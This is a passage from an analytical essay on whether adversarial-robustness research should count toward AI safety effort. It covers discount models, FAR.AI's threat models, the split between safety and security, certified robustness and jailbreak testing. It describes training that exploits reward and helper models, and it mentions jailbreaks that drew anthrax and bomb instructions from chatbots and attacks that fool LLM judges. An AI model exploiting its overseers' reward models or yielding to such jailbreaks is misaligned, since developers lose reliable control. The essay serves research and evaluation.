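Defenders of the narrow rule can reply that a researcher's motive is a rough but useful guide to the content of her work, because it affects which attackers she considers and when she thinks she has finished. A researcher who wants a publication can stop when her defence beats the previous benchmark score, but one who wants to prevent a chemical attack has to ask whether the attacker would simply rephrase the question or use another model. Checking motives may also take less work than having experts judge the usefulness of thousands of papers.

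It is unclear how well a researcher's motive predicts the usefulness of the work. Vojta, a commenter on Leech's post, wondered how much less useful research becomes when its author has never heard of the catastrophic risk it bears on. He thought the loss might be 10%, but wouldn't have been very surprised by 98%. Leaving the work out would be a serious mistake if the loss were 10%, but would hardly matter at 98% unless there was a great deal of such work. He added that even a large loss wouldn't be a reason to ignore academia, since persuading academics to work on the problem for its own sake could then bring huge gains.

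It is also hard to tell from papers why the research was done. One person who spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites could quickly summarise the research but struggled to work out why the academics had done it. A single paper may exist because the problem was interesting, a student liked it and a supervisor thought it might help with safety. If papers are counted when their introductions mention catastrophe, researchers can get their work counted by adding a sentence about it.

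Judging research by its content avoids this difficulty, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for counting robustness. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores whole research areas by how much they help prevent human extinction. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs gets 1 out of 10. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents reason and decide, gets 3, although people worried about advanced AI have done much of that work. The post calls its scores "entirely subjective", so they can't establish the value of either area, but they show that someone can reject motive as a test and still give most robustness research very little credit.

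A better narrow rule would count research if the failure it addresses could plausibly lead to catastrophe, whatever the researcher's motive. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would then count even if its designer had no interest in catastrophic risk. For a new robustness certificate for a holiday-photo classifier to count, a researcher worried about extinction would still have to explain how the certificate, or a method developed from it, could protect a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

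## The case for counting part of it, or counting it separately

If the test is whether a failure could plausibly lead to catastrophe, each paper either counts or doesn't. That works for a paper on filtering questions about nerve agents, but much robustness research has only some unknown chance of helping with a dangerous system. One option is to count such work at a reduced rate. Another is to count a paper only if the attacker it assumes matters. People who think security is a different subject from safety would count it separately.

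### Counting everything at a discount

Leech tried the reduced rate in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and then asked what share of their work helps to solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). His formula is:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities (what systems can do), and S is the share that goes into short-term safety (the safety of existing systems). CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety (the control of far more advanced systems).

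The formula's first term covers people who set out to make AI more capable and make it safer along the way. The second covers people who work on the safety of today's systems for its own sake. Robustness research could go in either. Leech uses it as his classic example of the blurred line between them, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very capable. Anyone who uses the formula has to put each robustness paper in only one term to avoid counting it twice.

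Suppose C is 0.9, CS is 0.05, S is 0.02 and SL is 0.1. These inputs are illustrative, not Leech's. The first term is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045 and the second is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the relevant share is 0.65%. Out of 90,000 researchers, that is 585 people. Of these, 405 are capabilities researchers, so in this example most of the academic contribution to AI safety comes from people who weren't trying to work on safety.

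Leech then reduces the result by 80%, assuming that work in a neighbouring area achieves a fifth as much per unit as work aimed explicitly at AGI. This makes the 585 people equivalent to 117. He considered the reduction very high and chose it for the sake of argument, because he wanted a lower bound. For the same reason, he left out industry and ignored some advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones and access to government funding.

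The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both terms. Lowering SL from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the estimate from 117 to about 12, while raising it to 0.3 increases the estimate to 351. The academic contribution could be a third as large as that of the 37 full-time safety researchers Leech knew of, or more than nine times as large, and nobody has measured SL well enough to say which. The number of AI researchers matters far less, since going from the bottom of Leech's range to the top raises the total only from 109 to 134.

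Shlegeris favoured a larger discount because he believed in focused attention, and his guess of 70% gives a rough figure. If the 37 people did 70% of the valuable work, everybody else did the equivalent of about 16 people's work. Divided among 585 academics, that is less than 3% of one person's work each, which implies a discount of about 97%. But if SL is 0.01, there are only about 59 relevant academics, and the same guess implies a discount of 73%, which is smaller than Leech's. So Shlegeris's 70% supports a larger discount only if there are many relevant academics.

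It is also unclear what the discount measures. Leech says he relied on the overlap fractions to account for whether people are actually trying to solve the problem, but grants that the fractions might not be suitable for this. If they do account for it, a further discount for lack of focus penalises academics twice, but if they don't, 80% may be far too lenient.

A single value of SL also doesn't show differences between subjects. Leech's best evidence that short-term work carries over is about transparency, which he says is a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals summarised by the researcher Evan Hubinger. Robustness might carry over more or less often than transparency, so estimating how much robustness research contributes would require a separate value of SL.

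One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* expected general research to yield less and less for a particular problem as a field grows and branches out. If so, a fixed discount would give too much credit to the thousands of robustness papers that came after the first few hundred. Another commenter pointed out that robustness and alignment are probably complements, meaning that we need both. A discount treats them as substitutes. At an 80% discount, five robustness researchers count as one alignment researcher, but if nobody worked on alignment, hiring five more robustness researchers wouldn't fill the gap.

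Leech recognised that his approach would fail if short-term and long-term safety are two separate kinds of problem, because short-term work would then have almost no relevance and a gradual discount would make no sense. In a later comment he said "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and added that any measure of productivity on the real problem would be better than his headcount. That seems right. His model shows that a small fraction of a huge field can matter, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to count 12 people or 351.

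### Counting by threat model

A flat discount gives the same credit to a certificate for photographs and a defence for a model that supervises other AI systems, as long as someone has judged both relevant. Counting by threat model separates them because they face different attackers. The best argument for doing so is in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. FAR.AI was writing about what to work on and didn't propose a way of counting, but its argument can easily be adapted into one.

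FAR.AI distinguishes the main system, which interacts with users and acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. Most plans for aligning advanced AI need helper models because they can evaluate a system's behaviour more quickly and cheaply than people can. One common helper is a reward model, which is trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

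This training searches for answers that score highly, whether or not they are good. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some odd kind of answer, training will tend to push the main system towards it, even if nobody intends an attack and the main system doesn't understand what is happening. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language models still score some gibberish highly, so developers have to penalise the main system for drifting too far from its original behaviour. People can easily spot gibberish, but they might miss the errors that a much more capable system finds, and the reward model would then be training that system to do things nobody wanted.

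FAR.AI worries less about attacks on the main system, because a well-intentioned system that people can sometimes trick isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can help repair its own faults. A secondary concern is that such a system might be unable to restrain hostile actors, including other AI systems. FAR.AI expects helpers to remain vulnerable, partly because its own researchers found ways to beat a Go program that plays better than any human.

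To compare alignment plans, FAR.AI rated the main system's ability to exploit its helper, its incentive to do so, and the overall risk. It calls the ratings subjective. Training on a reward model and scalable oversight both got medium for ability, high for incentive, and high for overall risk. Scalable oversight methods use AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone, for example by having the systems debate each other. These methods guard against a system that fools the human judge, but they fail if it can fool both the human and the AI helper.

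Imitation learning, in which a system copies examples of good behaviour, has low-to-medium risk. The system has little incentive to find a helper's mistakes because it gets no reward for doing so, and its most likely failure is copying its examples too closely. It also can't get much better than the people it copies.

FAR.AI rates ability "high" for only one scheme, which tries to get round this limit by letting an imitation-trained model consult copies of itself. The model is well placed to identify its own weaknesses, but it benefits from avoiding questions that would make its copies fail. FAR.AI therefore rates the incentive to exploit them low and the overall risk medium.

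Auditing tools, which test a finished system or look inside it, are rated low for ability, medium for incentive and low to medium for risk. If a system isn't trained on a tool's results, training doesn't directly reward it for fooling the tool. But a company is unlikely to discard an expensive model because it failed one check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance for an unsafe model to pass.

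Incentive seems to matter more than ability in these ratings. The scheme with high ability and low incentive is rated a lower overall risk than the two with medium ability and high incentive. If that is right, work on reward models deserves more attention than work on equally fragile tools that aren't used in training.

FAR.AI describes adversarial robustness as a relatively crowded area that has made only modest progress, and urges people to be selective about projects. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and very small distortions, while few researchers have studied highly capable, general systems under realistic threat models. FAR.AI adds in a footnote that people concerned with existential risk have paid comparatively little attention to adversarial robustness, so some parts of it may still be neglected, such as defence against an attacker who may change an input in any way. A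 single total for "adversarial robustness" would therefore combine a crowded problem with some that very few people work on.

Counting by threat model would also include papers that a keyword search might miss. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when some helpers are vulnerable. Developers could use several independent checks and prevent the main system from querying them. They could also periodically reset the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current helper, which would then only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way. A paper on these methods would address the threat from exploitable helpers but might never mention adversarial examples.

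The main difficulty with this rule is that FAR.AI's own argument relies on research that the rule would exclude. Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained against small distortions defeated the usual attacks but were still fooled by examples made to fool another model. FAR.AI cites this finding to show how a main system might satisfy a helper without becoming any safer. Papernot and colleagues weren't trying to protect a reward model, but someone designing one could learn from their paper. FAR.AI also expects that a solution to one of these problems could often be adapted to solve others. If so, the threat model in a paper's introduction is a poor guide to where its results will be useful.

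The rule could also let in too much. Companies have commercial reasons to stop chatbots from exploiting their reward models, since customers don't want gibberish. If every paper on this counts, the total will include a lot of routine work on language models, much of it unrelated to catastrophe. FAR.AI describes a self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving and 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and loses 10 for crashing. Someone with the right stickers could delay the passengers, but crashing would still lose the car points. A reward model can have a vulnerability that poses no serious danger, so the rule has to depend on what the attack could achieve as well as who carries it out.

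### Counting security as its own field

Many engineers would find it odd to count accidents and attacks together. Airlines try to prevent both crashes and hijackings, but they use different experts and equipment for each. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this traditional distinction to AI. Safety usually means preventing a system from doing harm, mostly accidental, to the world around it. Security usually means protecting the system itself from people who want to damage or exploit it. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has a safety problem, while poisoned training data is a security problem even before it causes any harm.

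Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base the distinction on intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm when inputs, goals, training data or conditions are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which lets the receiver detect accidental changes. Guarding against an attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key, because an attacker could alter the message and compute a new checksum.

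Both definitions split robustness research, placing work on unfamiliar inputs under safety and work on adversarial examples under security. The split has some technical basis, since training on random noise did almost nothing to protect early image networks from deliberate attack. It is less clear in the other direction. Qi and colleagues point out that a defence can make a model much better at handling ordinary noise even if attackers have learned to bypass it. A paper on such a defence might deserve to count as safety research despite having failed as security research.

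Some funders already make this split. Qi and colleagues describe a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation that lists robustness among its desired qualities but explicitly excludes research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded defences against adversarial attacks through a different programme. Someone who counted grants from the first programme would find plenty of robustness research and almost no work on adversarial examples.

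Treating security separately may also keep it from being forgotten. Qi and colleagues report that the US regulator of medical devices had to issue guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, although it already had a framework for managing risk. They also searched the technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was about AI security. Counting words is a crude test, but it suggests how easily a safety report can omit attackers. Lin and colleagues add that the distinction would help funders decide how much to spend on each kind of risk.

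Researchers disagree, however, about how the two fields fit together. Amodei and colleagues treated security as a neighbouring subject, while Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems inside AI safety. Qi and colleagues cite a definition by Joseph Thacker, from the security community, that makes AI safety a part of AI security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the two fields as complementary parts of one framework, with security protecting AI systems from threats and safety keeping their behaviour in line with human values. The same adversarial-example paper could thus count as safety, security, or both, depending on the definition used.

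Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security, which caused difficulties in talks about nuclear weapons. The shared word would also make it hard to separate the two fields by searching for keywords in Chinese papers.

Jailbreaks are the hardest case to classify. When an attacker gets past a chatbot's filters, Lin and colleagues count it as a security problem because the misuse is deliberate. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, counts preventing malicious use as safety and uses "security" only for technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) found that experts agree that AI security covers threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning, but disagree about what safety covers, with some including jailbreaks.

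Qi and colleagues offer a reason to study jailbreaks as a security problem, regardless of how much harm they do. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for making a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher can reply that the developer meant the safeguard to hold and somebody broke it, so it failed. Research on attacks and defences can then continue without settling how dangerous the answers are, and its lessons may be useful when models become more dangerous. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it means a security paper can succeed by its own standards without having made anyone safer yet. That is a good reason to leave it out of a total meant to measure work on catastrophe.

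Intent is an unreliable basis for a count, though. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some people give chatbots hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and it's unclear whether the resulting failures are accidents or attacks. FAR.AI's main concern, that a system in training will exploit its reward model, is even harder to classify because the attack has no human attacker. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and insiders as adversaries and assign misaligned objectives to safety, so this problem would count as safety. Yet a researcher working on it would borrow many of her methods from security. If an organisation moved her to its security team for that reason, its safety headcount would fall even though she was still working on loss of control.

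The two fields also depend on each other. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post that argues for treating them separately in regulation, accepts that an attack which stops a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians immediately becomes a safety problem. Qi and colleagues go further and say that security is often a precondition for safety, because attackers can disable safety measures. They want people who manage AI risks to consider both, and they warn that a law on "AI safety" might leave out security if its drafters used the term more narrowly than the researchers who advised them. A headcount carries the same risk, so if it reports security separately, it should show both numbers side by side. Otherwise, readers may take the smaller one for the whole effort.

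### The UK institute's new name

The British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute shows how little a label can reveal about the work behind it. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also get a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

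Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle added that the risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people. The institute, which has "security" in its name, was therefore still responsible for work on loss of control.

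Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting AI systems from people, while the government mostly used it to mean protecting people from others who use AI. A chatbot that helps a criminal write fraudulent emails may be a security problem in the government's sense even if it is working perfectly and its weights and training data are intact.

Outsiders disagreed about what the change meant. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) describes it as a turn towards defence and national security, citing a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

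The UK AI Security Institute's work in 2026 fits both labels, safety and security. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes its researchers sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. They report such weaknesses to the developers, who try to fix them. The institute has about 100 employees. Someone who sorted organisations by name would have moved all its staff from safety to security when it was renamed in February 2025, even though the minister responsible said their work was staying the same.

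The US government has dropped "safety" from the names of two AI bodies without replacing it with "security". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and that its AI Safety Consortium dropped "Safety" from its name about a year later. The consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, still planned a group on chemical and biological security. Counting organisations by name would miss this work.

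### Five papers under three rules

The table applies each approach to the same five invented papers. All five come from university groups that never mention catastrophic risk, so under Leech's discount each counts for at most a fifth of a paper. The threat-model column counts a paper if its attacker could help cause a catastrophe.

| Invented paper | Everything at an 80% discount | By threat model | Security as its own field |
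|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that tiny pixel changes can't alter a photo's label | 0.2 if the method carries over to advanced AI, otherwise 0 | No | Security |
| An alarm for medical scans unlike the training data | 0.2 if the method carries over, otherwise 0 | No, because there is no attacker | Safety |
| A filter for disguised questions about nerve agents | Probably 0 | Yes, if the count covers misuse | Disputed |
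| A reward model that is harder for the system in training to fool | 0.2 | Yes | Safety |
| Protection against theft of a powerful model's weights | Probably 0 | Yes, if the count covers misuse | Security |

Only the reward-model paper counts as safety in every column. The nerve-agent filter gets no credit in the first column because Leech defined AI safety as whatever helps control AGI, and a filter against human criminals probably doesn't. Someone who worries about misuse could keep Leech's method, but would have to widen the definition and estimate SL again.

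The last column groups the photo certificate with the protection for stolen weights, although a thief with a powerful model could do far more damage than someone who gets a photo mislabelled. The security total would therefore be of little use to a funder concerned with catastrophe unless it were split again according to what a successful attack could lead to.

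## Do adversarial examples and certified robustness bear on catastrophic risk?

In the table above, a robustness certificate for photographs counts as a fifth of a paper if its method carries over to advanced AI, and as zero if it doesn't. Judging whether it carries over requires knowing what these methods do and what assumptions about the attacker they rely on.

### Training against the worst case

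Ordinary training looks for the network settings that give the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Robust training has the same goal, except that an attacker gets to alter each input first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem like this:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

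Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker adds, chosen from a set S of permitted changes. L is the resulting loss when the network has settings θ, and E is the average over the inputs the network will receive. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging permitted change, and the outer minimum represents the defender's search for settings that keep that damage small. If the worst permitted change barely raises the loss on any input, no permitted attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

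Most researchers define S by limiting the size of the attacker's changes. In one common version, the attacker may alter each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. For each training picture, their program starts from a random point within the limit. It moves each colour value 2 steps in the direction that would raise the loss, then pulls back any value that has passed the limit of 8. It does this seven times. Then it adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered picture, as ordinary training does with the original. The program attacks each picture afresh every time it comes round, because the network has changed and the old alteration may no longer cause an error.

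The repetition matters because the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks remained vulnerable to attacks that took several steps, according to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit is large, a network can learn to handle only the narrow range of examples that a one-step attack produces. They also found that robust networks have to be large, and that small ones trained against the strong attack ended up giving every picture the same label.

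The method became standard, although its first results were modest on anything harder than handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the robust network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. After a 20-step attack, the robust network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues still thought their findings suggested that secure neural networks were "within reach".

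### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, since the next attacker may find attacks that the training program missed. Randomized smoothing, the technique behind the ImageNet guarantees described earlier, does provide a proof. To label a photograph, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary network label them and returns the most common label. A small change to the photograph makes little difference, because noisy copies of the altered picture look much like noisy copies of the original.

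Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise has strength σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

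If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For the proof's worst-case network, a change of size d lowers the winning label's share from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share. At d = 0.64 the share falls to one half, and beyond that the label can flip.

A change of 0.64 is very small for a whole photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, each can move by 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.00165. That is 0.42 of a brightness step on the scale from 0 to 255, and an ordinary image file stores only whole steps. Brightening every value by one step, which nobody would notice, is a change of 1.52, more than twice what the certificate covers. The classifier might well label the brightened picture correctly, but the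 certificate doesn't guarantee it. To extend the guarantee that far at the same noise level, the network would have to give about 99.9% of the noisy copies the same label. An attacker who changed only 100 values could change each by about 16 steps within the same 0.64.

Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The smoothed classifiers got 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from σ, pA and pB, so better mathematics alone won't help much. The remaining option is a network that classifies noisy pictures more accurately.

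Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) took that route in *DensePure*. They used an image generator to clean each noisy copy before the network labelled it, repeated the cleaning as many as 40 times with different random choices, and took a vote on the label. This was slow, as they acknowledged, but it considerably raised the share of pictures with a correct and guaranteed label.

| Size of change covered | Same change spread over every value of a 224 × 224 image | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Xiao and colleagues, 2022 |
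|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 of a brightness step | 49% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 29% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 19% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 12% | 25.8% |

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* quotes two of these results but gives the sizes as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which makes the guarantees look 255 times weaker than they are. The original paper gives 0.5 and 1.5, and also lists the 49% result from 2019 at 0.5, a size that Cohen and colleagues wrote as 127/255. The error barely weakens FAR.AI's point, because even the correct size of 1.5 amounts to about one brightness step when spread over the picture, and 54.6% is less than the 62% that an ordinary network scored on unaltered pictures in 2012.

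### Where accuracy stands

Defences without guarantees also improved quickly and then stalled. Researchers compare them on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests each image classifier with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually finds weaknesses that a defence's inventors missed. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a leaderboard from about 2024, almost certainly for CIFAR-10. The top classifier, trained with 50 million extra synthetic pictures, scored 93.27% on unaltered pictures and 71.07% under AutoAttack. The score under attack is about 25 points higher than the 2017 result, even though the test was tougher.

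Carlini was not impressed. In a talk from about the same time, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he recalled that progress up to 2020 had looked linear, and that at that rate the best score would have been about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, after some nine thousand papers, the best score on a task that any five-year-old can do had levelled off.

Most recently, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar verdict in *Position*. They call robustness to small changes "largely unsolved", and they kept that judgement in the version for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Carlini is a co-author, so the judgement isn't independent of the talk. They give no accuracy figure, and the best classifier of 2026 may do better than 71%, but people who have spent years on the problem evidently don't consider it solved.

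### The attacker who isn't there

Even a perfect solution would only stop attackers who keep their changes to an input within the limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumption, that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and couldn't find a convincing example.

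The usual example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misses it. An attacker could spend days designing subtle stickers, but could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them over. Similarly, a driver who subtly altered his number plate to fool a traffic camera would only cause a person to look at the photograph.

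Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences help this attacker, because they make the model less accurate on such inputs. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 figures, the ordinary network got 4.8% of unaltered pictures wrong and the robust one 12.7%, so someone trying pictures at random would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the first and about 8 in the second.

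Their most damaging evidence comes from an experiment on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which at that point nobody had broken using only the faint changes it was designed to withstand. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background in any way that left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which needed no access to the network's design or training data, drew a line across the picture at a random angle and typically succeeded within six tries. This was one network on a very simple task, but if a defence against faint changes doesn't carry over to a line drawn across the same digit, it's hard to see why it would carry over to a chatbot.

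Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the field in 2014, co-authored this critique but disagreed with part of it. He thought that how easily an attacker can find a model's errors matters more than how many it makes. A one-step attack finds errors in most undefended models almost every time, so a defence that stops it may be worth some loss of everyday accuracy. The acceptable loss depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison in the paper, a robust classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also saw research on small input changes as basic science that might help security later. He and his colleagues had meant it as a toy problem, hoping its solution would apply more widely. By 2018, the best solutions involved training directly on the toy problem and didn't seem to apply to much else.

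The evidence about real attackers supports the critics, although it consists of examples. Spammers draw advertisements from scratch as images, or misspell the words that a filter looks for. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen. These attackers need to deliver a sales pitch or a watchable fight, and don't care whether the result resembles some original. Potential victims didn't seem worried about adversarial examples. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about them, but remarked that the threat "looks futuristic". This is weaker evidence, since an organisation can't report attacks it hasn't noticed. We also can't infer much about a terrorist group or a hostile state from spammers. But those attackers would also have reason to choose the easiest method available, which would rarely involve invisible changes to a photograph.

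### Language has no small change

The assumption about small changes does not hold for misuse of language models. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers needed a limit for images because the correct label depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and gets the label "dog" has achieved nothing, and limiting the size of the change ensures that the picture still shows a cat. Developers want a chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. A role-play, a long conversation or a string of gibberish therefore counts as an attack if it works, even if it doesn't resemble a harmless prompt. Some attackers can also retrain the model or delete parts of it.

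Without a limit, there is no set S to search and no radius R to guarantee. Rando and colleagues therefore see little hope of giving defences for language models the kind of foundations that certificates have. Researchers could invent a limit, for instance by allowing the attacker to add only a fixed number of words before a request. They could perhaps prove something about that case, but the proof wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request as dialogue for a play.

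Language could be easier to defend in other respects. A text input might contain a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary, whereas an image can contain a million continuously variable numbers. The developer of a language model also only has to prevent certain outputs, while an image classifier must give the right answer every time. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard to prevent those outputs entirely when an attacker can split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. When someone raised the point about text with Carlini, he accepted that the problem might be easier, but said that nobody would be able to tell whether they had solved it. He said he could check a defence for image classifiers in two days, but didn't think anyone in the world could do the same for a language model.

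### What broken defences taught

Carlini's confidence about images comes from long practice. Developers train a network by adjusting its settings step by step to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the input and raise the loss, so anybody who can train a model can also attack it. Researchers still kept publishing defences that didn't work. In his talk, Carlini used as an example a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy appeared to rise to 100% under the paper's own attack. He reasoned that if moving in one direction raised accuracy, moving in the opposite direction should lower it. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

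Other researchers could have spotted the badly tested defences without running any code. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so this result shows that the defence was tested badly. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is a similar warning sign. Gilmer and colleagues credit Carlini and his collaborators with showing that 18 earlier defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

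These practices also apply outside image recognition. Someone evaluating a chatbot filter can design attacks for that particular filter, check that stronger attackers do better and invite outsiders to try. The same practices could help with loss of control. Carlini argues that if a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't do so by chance either. This is right if the adversary really can't, but a test shows only that a particular adversary failed. For image models, a thorough automated search that finds no attack gives some grounds for concluding that none would work. For language models, as Rando and colleagues point out, people still find better attacks by hand than programs do, so testing is much more likely to miss an attack that works.

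Rando and colleagues describe other ways testing has become harder. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it would be useless to a criminal, and an attacker can fool the judge as well. A defence that includes a filter much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge will miss most of the harmful answers that get past the filter. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's test. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the progress is mostly on typical attacks, with little improvement in the worst case.

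### When training finds the flaw

When a defence scores well because it makes the same mistakes as its judge, the problem resembles the one that worries FAR.AI most, in which a system in training exploits the helper model that scores it. The argument that this problem bears on catastrophic risk doesn't require a human attacker, because the training process itself searches for the helper model's mistakes.

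Such exploitation does happen. For example, reward models give high scores to some gibberish. Human judges make mistakes too. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It started from random play and was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or 6% against a hardened version. The attack won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, but it still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, far more than the 2,048 at which KataGo is already strongly superhuman.

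Reward models differ from KataGo in that developers can correct a reward model when they notice a problem, whereas KataGo doesn't learn during a match. Still, the experiment shows that a simple training process, given a score and many attempts, can find serious flaws in a system that is extremely good at its job. A capable helper model is therefore not necessarily safe from a less capable system in training. FAR.AI offers an argument, but no data, that exploiting a helper model could lead to catastrophe. These examples date from 2023 or before, so they can't show how often such exploitation happens in the far more capable systems of 2026.

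If the argument is right, robust reward models matter a great deal, but existing work on adversarial examples may not help to build them. A language model in training can produce any text. The penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour is the nearest thing to a limit on the size of a perturbation, but it applies to the model's behaviour overall and doesn't require each answer to stay close to a correct one. A certificate that covers small changes to a good answer wouldn't protect against gibberish that scores highly without resembling a good answer.

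### What has carried over

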